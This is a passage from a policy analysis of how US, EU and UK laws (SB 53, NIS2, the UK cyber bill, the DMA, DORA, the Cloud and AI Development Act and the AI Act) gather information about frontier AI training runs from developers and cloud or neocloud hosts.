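Rules for developers apply wherever the chips are, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether Oracle is a neocloud or whether Tern or Halyard is the provider. They will also still apply as OpenAI and Anthropic set up their own data centers. But the government gets information from only one company, the developer, which has an interest in what it reports.

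Suppose Orrery rents Tern's whole cluster for 60 days and then says that its new model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 doesn't apply. At peak 8-bit speed, the cluster could have done:

48,000 × 2.53 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 5.18 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations

If the training run was the only job, Orrery's claim would mean that it used about 8 percent of the computing power it paid for. That would be very wasteful, so a regulator with Tern's records would have good reason to ask questions. Orrery might answer that most of the time went to experiments. Tern could check this if it ran the scheduling software, but not if Orrery had rented bare machines. If neither Tern nor Halyard had any duty under the rules, the regulator might never see the mismatch.

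A host is well placed to report the size, timing and location of a training run, but not most of the other things that developers must report. It can't normally tell how a model performed in safety tests or what harm it later did. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes a case of underreporting in Europe, in which OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the European duty may be part of the reason. A report from OpenAI's cloud provider about OpenAI's computing use probably wouldn't have supplied the missing information.

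Hosts can also check only developers that rent computing power. Google and SpaceXAI mostly train on their own chips, so under BIS's proposal each would report both the cluster and the training run. Neoclouds supply only a small share of the main developers' capacity, so most host reports would come from large clouds and Oracle.

Embedded evaluators could do some of the checking at every developer, including those that own their chips. Anthropic, for example, has said it is delaying pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amazon and Google might notice a very large job on the chips they rent to Anthropic, but each sees only the chips it provides and may not be able to tell pretraining from a big experiment. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at the job itself. Anthropic has begun working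 with such evaluators, but no US law requires them yet.

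## Cloud and AI rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

American lawmakers have mostly put duties on AI developers rather than their cloud providers. In Europe, cybersecurity law already covers cloud companies, including neoclouds, but the duties it imposes concern security breaches and outages. The EU AI Act is the only European law under which an authority learns much about a frontier training run, and the developer provides that information.

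European laws select the companies they cover in several ways, which give different results for Nebius in Amsterdam, Nscale in London, and CoreWeave, an American neocloud with European sites:

| Law | Basis for coverage | Nebius | Nscale | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU cybersecurity) | Sector and size | Yes | For its EU services | For its EU services |
| UK cybersecurity law | Sector and size | For its UK services | Yes | For its UK services |
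| Digital Markets Act (EU competition) | Decision on each company | No | No | No |
| DORA (EU financial sector) | Decision on each company | No | No | No |
| Cloud and AI Development Act (EU proposal) | Foreign control, for public contracts | Might benefit | Uncertain | Probably at a disadvantage |
| EU AI Act | Training a large model | Only for its own models | Only for its own models | Only for its own models |

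### Cybersecurity law in the EU

NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, requires companies in important sectors to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Member states apply it through their own laws. The sectors include cloud services, which give customers remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and data center services, which house IT equipment and supply it with power and cooling.

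Renting out AI chips fits the directive's definition of a cloud service. Although the definition uses the word "shareable", it probably covers a cluster that one customer rents whole, as Microsoft does with Nscale's chips at Sines in Portugal. The directive's preamble includes private clouds, which serve a single customer. At Sines, Start Campus would therefore probably have duties as the data center provider, and Nscale and Microsoft as cloud providers. The US customer identification proposal would have placed no duties on Start Campus as the landlord.

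NIS2's size threshold excludes very few neoclouds. The directive generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees, or with more than €10 million in both annual revenue and assets. AI chips are so expensive that a neocloud can meet the financial test with hardly any staff. Rented at $3 an hour each, 500 Blackwell chips bring in about $13 million a year, and they cost $15 to $20 million to buy.

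Under NIS2, a cloud company normally answers to one EU country, the one where it makes its main cybersecurity decisions. Nebius presumably answers to the Netherlands, even for its data center in Finland. Nscale and CoreWeave probably make those decisions outside the EU, so they would answer to the country where they carry out their EU security operations or, if that is unclear, where they have their largest EU workforce. A company with no EU office must appoint a representative in an EU country it serves, so a neocloud that serves the EU entirely from abroad is still covered. NIS2 doesn't apply directly to Nscale's site at Narvik because Norway is outside the EU.

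The authorities get little information about what a neocloud's chips are used for. A neocloud registers its name, addresses, contact details, IP address ranges and the countries it serves. After a serious incident, it must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Nebius would have to tell the Dutch authority if hackers stole an unreleased model from one of its clusters, and the authority might learn whose model it was, but Nebius would not have to report a training run that finished without trouble. Inspectors can audit a neocloud and demand documents, but the purpose is to check its security.

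### Cybersecurity law in the UK

British regulations from 2018 already cover cloud companies above a similar size. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add data centers. The UK government's policy paper *Data centres* sets the threshold at 1 megawatt of IT power for most sites and 10 megawatts for a data center that serves only its owner.

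One megawatt runs about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s, so the threshold is far below frontier scale. The 23,000 chips that Nscale planned for Microsoft at Loughton would have drawn about 50 megawatts.

The data center duties apply to whoever provides the building and its power, cooling and security systems. When a neocloud rents space, that could be the landlord. Nebius, for example, rents space near London from Ark Data Centres. Ark would answer to Ofcom, the communications regulator, for the building, and Nebius would answer to the data protection regulator for its cloud service. A neocloud that develops its own site, as Nscale planned to do at Loughton, could have both sets of duties.

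The bill would also cover a developer that owns its data center, unlike rules that apply only to cloud providers. A data center serving only its owner would reach 10 megawatts with about 4,800 GB200s, and any site big enough for a frontier run would use well over that.

An operator would give Ofcom its name, address and contact details, name a representative, and report significant incidents, including some near misses. Ofcom could also request information, interview staff and enter the premises to check compliance. None of the listed duties requires the operator to name the customers who use the chips or describe their work.

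Ofcom could still improve the count of computing capacity if the government required operators to report each site's IT power, which it can do through secondary legislation. Operators will have to work out that figure anyway, because the threshold depends on it. Ofcom would then have an official number for every large British site, where Epoch AI has only estimates. Dividing that capacity between neoclouds and other companies would also require the tenants' names.

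The bill was close to passing in late November 2026. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on November 24, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as going through Parliament. The data center duties will need secondary legislation even after the bill becomes law, and ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, expects little practical effect until around 2028.

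Its scope could grow. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government proposed an amendment in October to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen, with details to follow in later regulations. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a Lords committee wanted ministers to go further and bring more organizations under cybersecurity rules. Officials could learn how a model had behaved from AI developers' incident reports, but these would be a poor way to find out how large a training run was.

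### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission impose extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. These duties restrict practices such as favoring the platform's own products or making it hard for customers to leave. The act covers cloud computing, but the Commission has so far applied it only to other services, such as app stores and search engines.

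In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, the two largest in the EU. On June 25, 2026, it announced its preliminary view that both should be designated gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (European Commission, 2026). Neither meets the act's numerical thresholds, but the Commission can also designate a company because of its market position. It pointed to their large, settled customer bases, the cost of switching away from them, and investment that seems to have outpaced competitors'. It also said they appeared to be keeping much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems.

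The Commission planned to make a final decision in November, according to Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. In early December, the designation was still unconfirmed, though two unnamed sources predicted it (Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). If the Commission designates AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, the companies will have six months to comply.

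The Commission is not considering Oracle, Google's cloud or any neocloud for designation, though the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* calls for an investigation of Google. A neocloud is unlikely to qualify soon. The numerical test requires 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and CoreWeave recently earned about two thirds of its revenue from two customers. The alternative test requires a provider to be long established and to have many businesses depending on it, and no neocloud has that position in Europe.

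Designation could still affect neocloud hardware indirectly. Microsoft's gatekeeper duties would apply when it sells access to Nscale's chips at Sines as part of Azure. Nscale would have no such duties because its customer is Microsoft.

Neoclouds might also gain some business if European companies found it easier to leave Amazon or Microsoft. Another EU law, the Data Act, is due to end most charges for switching cloud providers on January 12, 2027. It applies regardless of gatekeeper status, so neoclouds will generally have to comply too. These changes matter less for frontier training, since OpenAI and Anthropic already divide their work among several suppliers.

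The Commission may learn a lot from its investigations about prices, market shares and contracts, possibly including contracts with AI developers. But the gatekeeper duties don't require Amazon or Microsoft to report who is training a model, where, or with how much computing power.

### Critical suppliers under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) protects banks, insurers and other financial companies from technology failures. It lets EU supervisors directly oversee suppliers they designate as "critical". In November 2025 they designated 19, including hyperscale clouds, data center companies and network providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list also included Oracle and the data center company Equinix, but no neoclouds. Supervisors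 must update the list every year, so neoclouds could be added later.

HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* explains that the authorities began with the registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts. They then considered how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its financial customers were, whether those customers used it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

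A neocloud's total computing capacity therefore has little effect on whether it is critical under DORA. CoreWeave could double its European fleet without becoming critical if no banks depended on it, while a small neocloud running an essential payment system might qualify. A bank that rents chips from Nebius must still enter the contract in its register, so supervisors might know about that contract but not about a much larger one between Nebius and an AI developer.

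Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and demand documents about its security, subcontractors and plans for outages. A cloud company that hosts both a bank and a frontier training run may have to show that an accident in one part of its network wouldn't disrupt the other, but it wouldn't have to report the size of the training run.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU also wants to depend less on foreign clouds. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, reports that three non-EU hyperscalers control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

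The act is not yet law, so no neocloud has duties or advantages under it. *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliament Research, 2026), a briefing of November 18, still describes it as a proposal. Both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree to it.

The European Commission's proposal would create common "sovereignty" criteria for cloud services, with several levels of assurance. Member states would assess the risks of relying on foreign providers and decide which public services need which level. The criteria concern protection from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The proposal does not distinguish between neoclouds and hyperscalers as such.

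CoreWeave would have much the same problem as Amazon, since US law applies to both. Nebius is in a better position because it is a Dutch company, but its shares trade in New York, and assessors might have to consider the influence of its foreign investors. Nscale is harder to classify because Britain has left the EU. The proposal would give market access to partner-country companies that meet the required level, but Nscale would have to show that it does.

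Nscale's promise of EU-controlled computing at Sines could be hard to assess. If a public agency rents the chips there through Azure, it is buying from Microsoft. Assessors would then have to decide whether having the data centre in Europe and a British company that owns the chips makes up for the seller being American.

The proposal also aims to help smaller EU-based providers win public contracts, through joint purchasing and criteria that reward value added in the EU. This is the closest it comes to favoring neoclouds over hyperscalers. These measures could help Nebius, but they would also help a small general-purpose cloud based in the EU, and they would not help an American neocloud of the same size.

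Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory, according to European Parliament Research. But in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that the act would probably leave the market much as it is. One reason is that it ties sovereignty requirements to the protection of public order, a legal test that many public services wouldn't meet. If that reading is right, foreign clouds could keep most of their public contracts.

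Even a stricter version would have little direct effect on frontier training, because private developers choose their own suppliers. The Commission's aim of tripling EU data center capacity within five to seven years is more relevant. It wants to support projects that are innovative and sustainable or that spread capacity more evenly across the EU, and neoclouds might be able to propose such projects. By comparison, the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025 alone, although that figure is for chips and the EU target is for data centers.

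Sovereignty assessments would give authorities more information about who controls a cloud service. The Commission also plans to track new capacity through an existing yearly survey, which could produce better figures for Europe's data centers. As the Commission describes the proposal, neither the assessments nor the survey would collect details of individual training runs.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to the company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU. The act calls this company the model's "provider", which is easy to confuse with a cloud provider. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-6 Astra, even though Oracle supplied the chips.

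Stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ operations of training, a tenth of the figure in California's law. The act presumes that a model above this level poses "systemic risk". On 16-bit numbers and at 40 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples, some typical installations would reach it quickly:

| Installation | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 58 days |
| 12,600 GB300s, as planned at Sines | 9 days |
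| 100,000 GB200s, about the number used for GPT-6 Astra | 28 hours |

Five thousand H100s draw only about 7 megawatts, so many neoclouds could host a training run above the EU threshold. As under SB 53, the developer has the same duties wherever it trains the model.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs well in advance, so the Commission should often learn of a run before it ends. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, normally with an estimate of the computing used.

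The developer must also keep technical documents and provide them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. They cover:

- the computing used to train the model
- how long training took
- the model's known or estimated energy use
- its design and training methods

The EU can therefore learn considerably more about training than California can, including about runs in the United States. The public learns much less, because the Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk but the developer's technical documents can stay confidential.

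These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer that trained a model but never offered or used it in the EU might have nothing to report. Britain apparently has no comparable law in force, so a developer training on Nscale's chips in England would not have to report the run to the British government, but would have to report it to the EU if it planned to sell the model there.

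As with California's law, the act can still affect a neocloud through its contracts, because developers must protect both a high-risk model of this kind and the physical infrastructure it runs on. NIS2 already requires neoclouds in the EU to have many of the same protections, which should make it easier for them to give developers security guarantees.

The AI Act's documentation rules don't expressly require developers to name the cloud company they used or say where the chips are. The AI Office can ask a developer for more information when checking compliance, which could include where a training run took place. But if OpenAI named a neocloud's site, the AI Office would have no routine report from the neocloud to compare with OpenAI's answer.
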